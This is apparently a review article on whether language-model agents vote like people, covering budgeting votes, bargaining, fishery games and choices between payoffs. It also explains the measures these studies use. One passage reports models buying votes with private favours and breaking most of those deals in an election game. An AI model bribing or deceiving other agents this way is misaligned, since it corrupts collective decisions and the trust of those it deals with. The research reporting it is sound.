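This seems to conflict with the Swiss result, where selfish people differed from the rest, at least among the better-off. But the two studies measured different things. People have many reasons to prefer a presidential candidate, including the party and the rest of the programme. Fisman and colleagues found that African American participants favoured the total payoff more than white participants did, which by itself would predict fewer votes for Obama. But they voted for him overwhelmingly, for reasons that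 plausibly had little to do with redistribution, so the researchers had to allow for race and other characteristics before estimating the connection between preferences and votes. The American experiment also never let anyone pay to reduce another person's payoff, so it could not distinguish inequality-averse people from altruistic ones, and those two types disagreed about some of the Swiss proposals.

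The Danish elections add a case in which money depended on the votes. About 28% of the participants who had also played a dictator game took everything they could from the other person. In the second experiment, these people abstained more often than the rest (47% against 35%). Within group 1, they voted for the other party 4% of the time, against 9% for everyone else. But the more considerate participants were also somewhat more likely to vote for the other party in the baseline election, where doing so had no net benefit. Morton and Tyran found that the gap widened when voting for the other party was the ethical choice, so careless voting cannot explain all of it.

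All three studies connect what people do with small sums in private to how they vote or say they would vote. Self-interest would not produce this connection among the affluent Swiss, who on average stand to lose from redistribution. It is harder to say that the preference causes the vote, because nobody assigned people their preferences at random. A religious upbringing or a left-wing family could make someone both split money evenly and support higher taxes. Statistical controls remove only the influences that the researchers measured. Controlling for whether people place themselves on the left or the right would not help much either, because a dislike of inequality may be part of why they place themselves there.

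The connection is also loose. If support for redistribution followed a bell curve, a gap of 57% of a standard deviation would mean that a randomly chosen inequality-averse Swiss person with an above-median income supports it more than a randomly chosen selfish one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Anyone who builds a model agent from a person's choices about money and expects it to vote as that person does is relying on little more than this connection.

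## The Zurich budgeting vote: students compared with GPT-4 and LLaMA-2

The voting experiments described so far compared people's votes with those a selfish voter would cast, but *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared them with language models' votes. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2 fill in the same participatory budgeting ballots as 180 students in Zurich. GPT-4's votes followed the interests in its prompts more closely than the students' votes followed their own stated interests, and Yang and colleagues inferred that the students were also thinking of the community. The difference has several other possible causes.

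### The students' vote

*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) reports the human experiment, in which students from Zurich's two main universities voted online in March 2023 on how to spend an imaginary 60,000 Swiss francs (CHF) on city projects. The researchers had adapted most of the projects from a real budgeting vote the year before.

There were 24 projects, one for each combination of four districts (north, south, east and west), three categories (nature, culture and transport) and two costs (CHF 5,000 and 10,000). Each district had six projects and each category had eight, but only two projects matched both a given district and a given category. For example, the two transport projects in the north were safe bike paths around a park and more night buses.

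Before voting, each student named the district they felt most connected to and divided 100 points among the three categories according to how much they cared about each. They then voted on the same list several times, with a different kind of ballot each time. The comparison with the models uses four of these:

- approve any number of projects
- choose exactly five
- distribute ten points
- choose five and rank them

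Most of the results below come from the ballot with exactly five choices.

The researchers paid each student up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much of the budget went to projects that the student had chosen. Students therefore earned more by choosing winners, especially expensive ones, whether or not those projects were in their own district. This incentive differs from those in the paid experiments in which a selfish vote conflicted with an ethical one.

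### The models' vote

Yang and colleagues ran 180 agents on each model, to match the 180 students. The basic prompt described the vote, listed the projects and identified the agent as a university student in Zurich. Another version added a persona built from one student's survey answers.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a student who felt connected to the north district and gave 60 points to transport, 30 to nature and 10 to culture. The persona described a student "from Nord district" with "a strong preference for transport", who found the district moderately important, the category very important and the cost not important at all. A category with more than 50 points became a strong preference, and one with 33 to 50 points became a plain preference. The persona left out any category with fewer than 33 points, including nature, to which this student had given 30. It also described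 the student as coming from the north rather than feeling connected to it.

### Two measures of similarity

To compare an agent's votes with those of its student, Yang and colleagues used *Jaccard similarity*. This is the number of projects that both voters chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a student votes for projects 5, 6, 11, 17 and 24, and an agent votes for 5, 11, 12, 17 and 23. Together they chose seven distinct projects, and both chose three of them, so the similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. Two voters who each picked five of the 24 projects at random would score about 0.13 on average.

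For the collective result, the researchers ranked the projects by their total votes and compared the students' ranking with the agents' using *Kendall's tau*. This measure goes through every pair of projects and checks whether both rankings put the same one higher:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

If the students rank four projects A, B, C, D and the agents rank them B, A, C, D, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0.

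Jaccard similarity measures how closely each agent's vote matches its own student's. Tau compares only totals, so the agents could score well on it even if none of them voted like its own student.

### How closely the models matched the students

| Voters | Average similarity to the student's five votes (Jaccard) | Similarity to the students' collective ranking (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.13 | 0 |
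| LLaMA-2 | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.30 | 0.54 |

Without personas, LLaMA-2 voted almost at random. GPT-4 with personas came closest to the students on both measures. A Jaccard score of 0.30 corresponds to about two shared projects out of five, compared with one for random voters. A tau of 0.54 means both rankings put about 77% of project pairs in the same order.

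When the students chose five projects again, this time to rank them, 73 of the 180 picked the same five and another 66 changed only one, so the average similarity between a student's two ballots must have been between 0.65 and 0.75. The students filled in both ballots in one session and may have remembered their earlier choices, but GPT-4's 0.30 is still far lower and left much room for improvement.

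Some of that 0.30 must also come from projects that were popular with everybody. Comparing each agent with a student it was not based on would show how much the persona captured about the individual.

Without personas, each model strongly favoured some projects that the students didn't. GPT-4 favoured transport, and gave free bike-repair workshops more than five times the share of votes that students did. LLaMA-2 gave a children's festival almost eleven times the students' share. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on a stereotype of what university students want. Personas made GPT-4's votes more varied and closer to the students'.

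The distribution of the models' votes matched the students' poorly. When students could approve as many projects as they liked, they approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, with a median of 10. GPT-4's median was 5 and LLaMA-2's was 7, and both models varied much less than the students. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1 to 1.5 made its votes more diverse. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the similarity) between agents' votes rose from 0.44 to 0.67, while tau fell only from 0.39 to 0.37. But at temperatures high enough to match the students' diversity, the votes also became more random.

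The order of the list also affected the models' votes. Reversing it changed LLaMA-2's collective ranking so much that tau fell to −0.2. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but renumbering the projects in reverse moved some of its least popular ones up. Neither model simply voted for the projects listed first. The students all saw the projects in one order, so it is unknown how much a different order would have changed their votes.

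Yang and colleagues also asked agents to reason about their interests before showing them the projects. GPT-4's similarity to the students did not change, and LLaMA-2's fell from 0.21 to 0.19, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The reasons agents gave are a poor guide to their motives. In one set of sample replies, a GPT-4 agent without a persona gave all ten points to bicycle projects and explained that these "would directly benefit my daily life and the lives of my peers". When asked to rank five projects, the same agent chose none of those projects and wrote about community building, children's education and road safety. A researcher could call the agent self-interested or public-spirited, depending on which reply they read.

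### Votes for one's own district and category

Yang and colleagues judged how self-interested the voters were by how many votes each gave to projects in their own district and preferred category. They write that the students typically gave nearly half their votes to projects "within their self-reported district and preferred urban category". This could mean projects that match the district, the category, both or either, and the share expected by chance is different in each case. Of the 24 projects, six are in a given district (25%), eight are in a given category (33%), and twelve match at least one of the two (50%). If the figure counted projects that match at least one, "nearly half" would be no more than chance.

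The researchers' graph shows district and category separately. On the five-choice ballot, students gave an average of 44.8% of their votes to their own district and 48.3% to their preferred category, both well above chance.

When given personas, GPT-4 favoured its own district and category even more than the students favoured theirs. Yang and colleagues think this suggests that the students' choices reflected concern for others as well as self-interest, and they describe GPT-4 with personas as more self-interested than people.

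This measure treats a vote outside a person's stated interests as a sign of concern for others. Someone voting at random would therefore seem more concerned for others than the average student, since three quarters of their votes would go to other districts. LLaMA-2 without personas voted much like a random voter, but only because nobody had told it which district was its own.

Even a completely selfish student would have had to vote for some projects outside their district or category. Only two projects matched both, so each of the other three votes could match at most one. The share of votes matching the district and the share matching the category could therefore add up to no more than 140%. With random voting, the two shares would add up to about 58%. The students' shares added up to 93%.

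The share of votes that matched neither interest is also unclear, but it was between 7% and 47%. The 93% total counts a vote twice if its project matches both interests. Such projects can account for at most two of a student's five votes, or 40%, so at least 53% of the students' votes matched at least one interest.

The students' apparent concern for others also changed with the ballot. The share of votes for their own district was 37% when they could approve any number of projects, 45% when they chose five, and 53% when they distributed five points. With no limit, students approved 10.6 projects on average, but no district had more than six, so many of their votes had to go elsewhere. On the points ballot, they could give several points to one favourite project. It seems unlikely that their concern for the rest of the city changed between ballots.

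### Other explanations for the remaining votes

The students were too consistent to have cast half their votes carelessly. Most of them chose nearly the same five projects twice, and their collective rankings on the four kinds of ballot had an average tau of 0.81. They seem to have had definite reasons for their choices, even when those reasons had little to do with district or category. Their averages alone can't show this, because the averages would be almost the same if the students had deliberately cast 26% of their votes for their own district and 22% for their preferred category, and the rest at random.

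One such reason could be a taste for variety. Suppose a student values one bike project at 10, a second at 6 and a third at 3, because they can only cycle in so many places. They value a park at 5. With three votes, they choose two bike projects and the park, although their preferred category is transport and they haven't considered anyone else.

The survey also asked about only a few of the things that make a project useful to someone. One student in the human experiment voted for bike lanes and trees in the east, a festival in the east, night buses in the north and a free bathing area in the south. These projects cover three districts and all three categories, but they could easily all be in places where one person cycles, goes out and swims. A persona made from that student's survey answers would not include where the student does these things. GPT-4 had little information beyond the district,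 the category and how important each was, so it unsurprisingly relied on them too heavily. It would probably have done so even if every student had been completely selfish.

The students had another selfish reason to vote outside their own district, since they earned more if they chose projects that other students also wanted. This effect may have been small, because they rated the importance of a project's chance of winning at only 1.99 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.13 for category and 3.29 for location. The payment also complicates another of Yang and colleagues' conclusions, that models could help voters consider costs more. LLaMA-2 preferred cheaper projects and the students did not, but the students earned more when an expensive project they had chosen won than when a cheap one did.

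The prompt's wording may matter most. It asked the agents what they would "personally like to be funded" and told them to select projects "out of your personal interest". The version with step-by-step reasoning also asked about "personal interests". The students' five-choice ballot told them only to select exactly five projects. An agent that favours its own district after such a prompt may be following instructions, so its votes are weak evidence of how it would weigh other people's interests without those instructions.

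This doesn't mean that the students were selfish. Their ratings in the same experiment are better evidence than their votes that they cared about fairness. Yang, Hausladen and colleagues showed the students two simulated results. One came from the usual rule, which funds the projects with the most votes until the money runs out. The other came from the *method of equal shares*, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support, so that smaller groups get something too. On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the equal-shares result fairer, at 3.61 on average against 2.99. Their ratings of that result barely depended on how many of their own five projects it funded (a correlation of 0.02). However, they gave up nothing by rating it fairer, and a person can approve of a fair rule and still vote for projects that benefit them.

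### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The Zurich ballots can't be used to estimate public spirit, because nobody measured how much each project would benefit the voter or anyone else.

A better experiment would start by asking participants how much they would personally gain from each project. Researchers would then randomly vary how many residents each project was said to help, especially in places the participant never visits. This would change the benefit to others but not the participant's own. The number of extra residents a project must help before a participant chooses it over a personal favourite would give an estimate of gamma, the voter's level of public spirit. Varying how well-off those residents were would also show whether participants cared about the total benefit or about inequality.

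A few additions would test the other explanations:

| Possible cause of votes outside one's own interests | What to change | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | The number of people a project helps | Projects that help more people gain votes |
| Noise | Repeat the ballot a week later | Many of these votes change |
| Taste for variety | Add similar projects to the list | Participants still choose only one or two of them |
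| Incomplete personas | Give agents the participant's ratings of personal benefit | Agents vote much more like their participants |
| Payment for choosing winners | Pay everyone the same | More votes go to projects in one's own district or category |
| Instructions to follow personal interest | Give people and agents the same neutral wording | Agents favour their own district and category less |

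One vote rarely matters, so a voter gives up almost nothing by voting generously. Researchers could change this by picking one ballot at random and funding only the projects on it.

### Aarau, American elections and later work

In *Generative AI voting* (2024; final journal version 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras tested six language models on real votes. In 2023, the Swiss town of Aarau let residents decide how to spend CHF 50,000, with each voter distributing ten points among 33 projects. The researchers built agents from 505 voters who had also answered a survey, 3,314 residents who had voted on five hypothetical projects in that survey, and about 17,000 Americans who had taken part in national election surveys.

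Majumdar and colleagues took every pair of options where a voter preferred one to the other and counted how often the agent had the same preference. If a voter can choose only one option, this measures only whether the agent chose it too, so the chance level is easy to calculate.

| Vote | Options | Average individual agreement | Chance level if each voter picks one option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau, actual vote | 33 | 5.7% | 3% |
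| Aarau, survey vote | 5 | 28% | 20% |
| US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 | 2 | 84.5% | 50% |

The last two columns are only roughly comparable because the Aarau averages include other kinds of ballot, which have different chance levels. But the agents clearly did well only in the American elections. The prompts for those elections included the voter's party and ideology, which are enough to predict most Americans' votes without any information about their concern for others.

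The Aarau personas were much more detailed than those in Zurich. They covered age, education and politics, the types of project that voters favoured, whom they wanted to help (such as families or elderly people), and whether they wanted the result to represent everyone proportionally. The language models' ballots still had low agreement with those of individual voters, so longer personas may not be enough to fix the problem in Zurich, at least if they consist of general survey answers. An ordinary neural network trained on the same information did only slightly better than the language models, which suggests that the answers didn't contain enough information to predict a person's ballot.

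The agents came much closer to the collective result. Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, agreement on which projects won averaged about 70%. Much of this stability comes from the voting rule, since cheap projects need little support to win under equal shares. In Aarau, equal shares funded 17 projects, while the usual rule would have funded 7. Even with 80% of voters missing, 84% of the equal-shares winners stayed the same. A town could therefore get much the same result from agents that reflected very little about its residents.

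Evidence from Brazil suggests that people's earlier choices may be more useful for predicting their preferences than their descriptions of themselves. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained six models on Brazilians' choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The models generally predicted further choices better than a rule that assumed people always prefer the policies of the candidate who shares their stated political orientation. This is consistent with the idea that the Zurich personas left out too much, though the models were trained on people's choices and not their reasons.

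Nobody appears to have repeated the Zurich comparison with newer models, although GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 are now long out of date. The Aarau study included DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), but it performed about as well as the older GPT-3.5. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) used GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 to forecast how many votes each project would receive in budgeting votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. A model can forecast these totals well without voting as any particular resident would.

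## Agents that vote on shared resources and joint plans

The Zurich and Aarau agents voted on projects that could not affect them. In other experiments, a vote determines how many points an agent's group receives, or whether the agent stays in the game. These votes are closer to the human elections in which one option paid the voter and another was better for everyone. But in most of the prompts, researchers tell the agents whose interests to serve, and they have rarely compared the agents with people who did the same task.

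### Representatives told to serve their own group

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model play three representatives and told each to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly asked for a plan, another (the proposer) put a single plan to the vote, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. These were the payoffs in one game with Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B:

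| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requester voted no, the other two voted yes, and everyone received the fallback.

Ali ran 60 such games, each with two copies of the proposer, which produced 120 offers. Of these, 37 would have left every group better off, and all 37 passed. The other 83 would have reduced one group's points, and that group's representative voted no every time.

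A selfish voter would vote this way, but so would an inequality-averse one, since the offer in the table also leaves the requester's group far behind the others. A strongly public-spirited voter would have accepted the loss of 9 points because the offer raises the total from 125 points to 181, or by about 19 per group. Accepting would require putting more than about a third of the weight on the average gain and the rest on the requester's own loss.

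These results reveal little about what the model would do without instructions. A lawyer who turns down a bad settlement for a client may still be generous with their own money. Ali had also screened the models. To qualify, a model had to get at least 23 of 24 test decisions right and reject all six offers in which its own group would lose and its vote was decisive, so a model that accepted such a loss for the sake of the others would have failed. The 83 refusals therefore show that a model selected for following the instruction continued to follow it.

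In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, Ali compared voting rules. In 12 games, the groups' interests conflicted and only one of the eight plans in each game helped everyone. Each game produced two final votes under each rule. When two yes votes were enough, 15 of the 24 final plans passed, and one group lost points under each. When all three had to agree, only two plans passed. Both helped everyone, and the groups received the fallback in the other 22 cases.

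The unanimity rule protected the losing group, but it didn't make the representatives more considerate. If Ali had counted the majority-rule ballots under the unanimity rule, all 15 harmful plans would have failed. The representatives also adapted little to the veto. Under unanimity, the two who were not proposing made 24 counteroffers, none of which was the plan that helped everyone, and the proposers put that plan to a final vote only twice.

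Even a selfish proposer should have looked for a compromise. In the game in the table, the proposer's group ended with 41 points but would have received 57 under the other compromise. In the Qwen games, Ali showed one copy of each proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, and agreements that helped everyone rose from 6 to 31 out of 60. The proposers' instructions and payoffs had not changed, so they had probably failed earlier because they did not anticipate the veto. Someone who saw only the agreements might have mistaken the improvement for greater concern for others.

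Ali's study had no human players. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025; a different Ali) studied people in a related kind of game. As the game became more complex and players found it harder to tell who was in a strong position, proposers moved towards equal divisions, largely because the other players began to put substantial weight on fairness. But the games are too different for this result to show whether people would have found the compromises the models missed.

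### Legislators and elected managers

*PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole political systems with four fairly small open-weight models. Agents playing legislators debated and voted on 100 fictional bills, then explained their votes. More than 60% of the explanations cited the legislator's constituency, its industries or its jobs, while only about 1–2% mentioned national or public interests.

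The prompts largely explain this. None of them instructed legislators to consider the country as a whole. Legislators elected by a district were told that their first duty was to maximise its economic interests, and that "your district comes first" if these conflicted with the party line. Those elected from a party list were told to follow the party line unless there was an overwhelming reason not to.

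The agents did not always follow their instructions. When the district's interest and the party line conflicted, district legislators voted for the district in 54% of cases with Google's Gemma 4 but only 6% with Qwen3-14B. In the other cases, they sided with the party or abstained, so these departures aren't evidence of concern for the public either.

Onami and colleagues compared their simulated elections with real results from seven countries, but they had no human benchmark for the legislators' votes. Even the elections provide little evidence about concern for others. In the hypothetical elections, richer agents tended to support more conservative parties, as richer people do, but the prompt had told the agents to choose the policies "most favorable to your own economic circumstances".

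Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, added elections to a five-agent public goods game in which one agent, the manager, could reward or punish the others. The agents elected a manager every five rounds, and the sitting manager could run again. Groups of copies of one model kept their manager in all 27 elections, while groups that mixed models replaced theirs in 4 of 48.

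The researchers call this entrenched leadership and attribute it to challengers splitting the opposition vote. The agents may also have had little reason to change leaders. In one set of games with elected managers, five of the six models contributed something in at least 96% of their decisions.

More models tried to buy votes when the manager received a salary. Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen offered other agents private favours for their votes even when the job was unpaid. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did so only when it paid five extra tokens a round, and GPT-4o never did. The agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. Here, too, the prompt told every agent to maximise its own total earnings, and Seyedin and colleagues had no human sample to show how often people given the same instruction would sell their votes.

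### Voting to remove a member

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) used a simulated fishery to test whether an instruction can account for a vote by changing only the instruction.

Five agents share a lake, and each needs seven units of fish a round. The fish left after each harvest double, up to the lake's capacity. At a capacity of 100, the agents can take 50 units a round indefinitely, and they need 35. In the condition called fatal scarcity, capacity falls to 56 and the sustainable catch to 28, enough for exactly four agents. The agents can write laws, including laws that remove a member, and pass them by majority vote. In the ordinary games, they approved 1.6% of the proposed removals that named the agent to be removed.

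To find out why, Rehm had agents from eight models vote on the same law, which removed a named agent. Rehm varied only the level of scarcity, whether the law removed the voter or a peer, and a short note in the prompt. Two of the notes were about motives.

| Note | Voters approving their own removal under fatal scarcity | Change in approval of own removal, all scarcity levels | Change in approval of a peer's removal, all scarcity levels |
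|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | – | – |
| Duty to the community | 91% | +36 points | +6 points |
| Act in own interest | 2.5% | −14 points | +13 points |

Each percentage in the first column comes from 80 ballots, so 2 of 80 agents were willing to go with the self-interest note, and about 73 were willing with the duty note. Rehm concludes that the agents had almost no stable disposition towards sacrifice.

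The ballots without a note better show what the models do by default. Agents' approval of their own removal rose from 4% when fish were plentiful to 8% when they were just sufficient and 34% under fatal scarcity. The duty note also had almost no effect when fish were plentiful and removing someone saved nobody. The votes therefore depended partly on whether a sacrifice would help the others, as a public-spirited voter's would. But under fatal scarcity an agent that stayed might starve anyway, so it also had less to lose by agreeing to leave.

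Harm to a peer had surprisingly little effect on whether agents approved removing it. A note that the removed agent would not survive lowered approval by 10 points, compared with 28 points for a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning.

The ballot's description of the law also had a large effect. In a separate test, Rehm used a law that could remove an agent either immediately or in a later round. The law was approved by 8% of voters when removal was immediate and the ballot named the victim, and by 55% when removal was deferred and the ballot named no victim. Naming the future victim cut approval by 39 points when the victim was the voter and by about 5 points when the victim was a peer.

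This resembles the behavior of the Innsbruck students, who voted more selfishly when they could avoid finding out how their choice affected the climate. But the agents were given this information, and two thirds of those voting on a deferred removal mentioned it in their reasons. Rehm included no human voters, so it is unclear whether people would react as strongly as the agents did to a name or to one sentence about duty.

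### Voting on a common rule

Starting instructions had a weaker effect in another fishery. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave each agent an altruistic starting norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". The agents then fished, saw how others were doing, could punish one another, and voted each round on a group norm. The researchers counted the rounds, up to 50, before the fish ran out or an agent starved.

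When fish grew back slowly, groups of larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started altruistic, while smaller models failed early either way. When fish grew back quickly, selfish groups of smaller models often did better, because altruistic ones sometimes caught too little and starved. In that setting, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival, and the mix of altruistic and selfish agents explained only 2%. The starting norm may have mattered less than Rehm's note because the note applied to a single ballot, whereas these agents had many rounds of experience to weigh against the norm.

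The vote itself seems to have helped groups last longer. In tests with three models, groups that could vote on a norm but not learn from more successful peers lasted 27 rounds on average. Groups that could learn but not vote lasted 18, and groups that could do neither lasted 16. GPT-4o groups were an exception, lasting only about 17 rounds with the vote alone.

A vote for restraint doesn't necessarily show concern for others, because a limit on everybody's catch also protects the voter's own supply. Gupta and colleagues checked their simulation against findings about people, such as the decline in cooperation when punishment stops, but they used simple rule-following agents, so there is no human benchmark for the language models' votes.

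### The same vote with people and models

One experiment does have matched human data, though it comes from a master's thesis at Delft. In *Reproducing the “Flip a Coin or Vote” experiment*, Hutschemaekers (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o repeat a laboratory experiment that Hoffmann and Renes published in 2021.

Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that would pay or cost each member a private amount. In one version the amounts were −3, −1, 1 and 3 euros, all equally likely. Each member first chose between two decision rules, and the computer applied one member's choice at random. There were four rules in all:

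- a majority vote
- a coin flip
- never carrying out the project
- a rule under which members state what the project is worth to them, it goes ahead if the sum is positive, and side payments reward honesty

The human data contain 2,700 decisions by 150 people, and each model faced the same decisions.

Neither model chose rules as people did. For each pair of rules, Hutschemaekers compared the share of people who preferred one rule with the share of agents who did. The average gap was 28 percentage points for GPT-3.5 (over 14 versions of the experiment) and 16 for GPT-4o (over four). GPT-4o was at least as good as people at choosing the rule that served its own interest. It was also more honest under the rule with side payments. With the standard prompt, it stated the true amount 91% of the time, compared with 68% for people.

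The majority votes are more relevant to concern for others, because a member could vote for a project that would personally cost them money.

| Voter | Voted yes when the project would pay them | Voted no when it would cost them |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5, told to be self-interested | 100% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5, told to be inequality-averse | 99% | 89% |

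GPT-3.5's explanations suggest that it was often confused, which may be why it looks like the most generous voter here. One agent that stood to lose 3 euros wrote that it would clearly benefit from the project. Telling the model to dislike inequality also made it vote more in line with its own payoff, though not by as much as telling it to be self-interested. Perhaps any extra sentence about motives made it take the amounts into account more.

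The human votes don't rule out concern for the group either. Suppose the possible amounts are −3, −1, 1 and 7 euros, and a voter stands to lose 1. If the other two vote by their own interests, this voter decides the outcome only when one of them gains and the other loses. The gain is 4 euros on average and the loss is 2, so the project is worth 1 euro to the whole group, or a third of a euro each. The public-spirit formula then has the voter support it only if gamma, the weight on the average gain, is above 0.75. If the amounts are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the same voter should oppose it at any gamma. Most voters could therefore care a good deal about the others and still vote as a selfish person would.

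The conditions also differed. People played 18 rounds and saw the result of each, while the models made each decision afresh, with shorter instructions. Both models are now old. Still, unlike the other experiments, the thesis includes a record of what people did with the same options.

### No replication of the ethical elections

No one appears to have tested language models in the Innsbruck votes on redistribution, or in the elections of Feddersen and colleagues or of Tyran, in which voters could support an ethical option at their own expense.

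The closest study is probably *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which adapts a study by Frohlich and Oppenheimer for language models. In the human study, 34 groups of five students discussed principles for distributing income and tried to agree unanimously on one, which they confirmed by secret ballot. Their choice determined real payoffs, but the students did not know which of five income classes they would be in, so a selfish student could support help for the poor as insurance. By contrast, voters in the ethical elections knew what each option would pay them.

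In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents elect a planner who sets their taxes, and in some cases a majority exploits the rest. One candidate's platform described a tax plan as "sounding fair to the median voter" while protecting the candidate's own returns. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) varies whether the prompt encourages sincere, strategic or civic voting, but compares each ballot with the one that would be best for the voter, not with human ballots.

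It is therefore unknown whether models vote more ethically when a single vote has a smaller chance of deciding the outcome, as Feddersen and colleagues' participants did. Researchers could easily test this by stating that chance in the prompt and varying it.

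## Choosing between two payoffs: the Charness–Rabin games

Votes reflect both a voter's concern for others and their guesses about how everyone else will vote. In a simpler test, one person chooses between two splits of money. The splits can have different totals, so the choice can distinguish a person who wants equality from one who wants everybody to have more. A dictator game with a fixed sum can't do this, because the total is the same whatever the dictator gives.

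In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, Charness and Rabin (2002) gave people in Barcelona and Berkeley a series of these choices. The table shows six of them, with the chooser's points listed before the other person's. The last three columns each show what a chooser would do if they cared about only one thing.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | People choosing option 1 | Cares only about own payoff | Cares only about a small gap | Cares only about the total |
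|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | 27% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 600 / 300 | 500 / 700 | 67% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | 52% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 400 / 400 | 400 / 750 | 31% | either | 1 | 2 |
| 800 / 0 | 400 / 400 | 78% | 1 | 2 | either |
| 200 / 800 | 0 / 0 | 100% | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When choosers got 400 points either way and could give the other person an extra 350, 69% did so. Anyone who disliked being behind even slightly should have refused. When giving the 350 points cost the chooser 25, 48% still did it. Charness and Rabin conclude that people care more about raising payoffs, especially for whoever has least, than about reducing differences.

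Nobody chose 0 / 0 over 200 / 800. Under the Fehr–Schmidt function, anyone with an alpha above one third would have chosen 0 / 0, because 200 − 600 × alpha would be below zero. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that 70% of people have an alpha of at least 0.5, but they based this on refusals of stingy offers in ultimatum games. Nobody had made an offer here, so much of the apparent dislike of being behind in ultimatum games may be anger at the proposer.

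### One weight when ahead, another when behind

Charness and Rabin's utility function lets the chooser put a different weight on the other person depending on who has more. If $x$ is the chooser's payoff and $y$ the other person's, then

$$U = \begin{cases}(1-\rho)\,x + \rho\,y & \text{if } x > y\\ (1-\sigma)\,x + \sigma\,y & \text{if } x < y\end{cases}$$

Rho is the weight the chooser puts on the other person's payoff when ahead, and sigma is the weight when behind. The full version has a third term that lowers both weights if the other person has behaved badly, but it drops out here because the other person does nothing. Both weights are 0 for a selfish person and one half for someone who cares only about the total payoff. An inequality-averse person has a positive rho and a negative sigma. The Fehr–Schmidt function is the same formula with rho equal to beta and sigma equal to minus alpha.

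The first two rows of the table show why two weights are useful. In both, the chooser can give up 100 points to give the other person 400, which raises the total from 900 to 1,200, but 73% did so in the first row and only 33% in the second. In the first row, keeping 700 is worth 700 − 500ρ and the equal split is worth 600, so the chooser shares if ρ is above 0.2. In the second, keeping 600 is worth 600 − 300ρ, while helping leaves the chooser behind and is worth 500 + 200σ.

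Someone with a rho of 0.4 and a sigma of −0.2 compares 500 with 600 in the first row and shares. In the second row they compare 480 with 460 and keep the money. Many participants seem to have been like this, willing to pay to bring somebody up to their own level but not to let that person overtake them. The comparison is a little rough, since the first group was in Berkeley and the second in Barcelona, and each had at most a few dozen people.

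### Language models with and without instructions

Horton and colleagues gave these six choices to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, 100 times each at a temperature of 1. Without a persona, none of them chose as the human participants had. Llama mostly took the larger payoff for itself, while the other three tended to choose the larger total payoff. Each model was fairly consistent, whereas people were often divided. The original article is almost certainly in the models' training data, so training on an account of an experiment evidently doesn't make a model reproduce its percentages.

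The researchers then gave the models one of three single-sentence personas, which told them to care only about "fairness between players", "the total payoff of both players" or "your own payoff". The models followed these almost perfectly. The main exceptions were Llama and DeepSeek, which often chose 200 / 800 over 0 / 0 even when told to care only about fairness. Strictly, they failed to follow the instruction, though every human participant also chose 200 / 800.

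For each model, Horton and colleagues then chose the mix of total-maximising, fair and selfish personas that minimised the squared difference from the human percentages across the six games.

| Model | Total-maximising | Fair | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 0% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 10% | 53% |

(Their list of human results has 68% choosing 400 / 400 over 400 / 750, which looks like the share for the other option. The mixtures themselves appear to come from the right figure. With agents that follow their instructions perfectly, a human share of 31% gives Llama's 51% selfish agents, and 68% does not.)

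### Is the mixture evidence about people?

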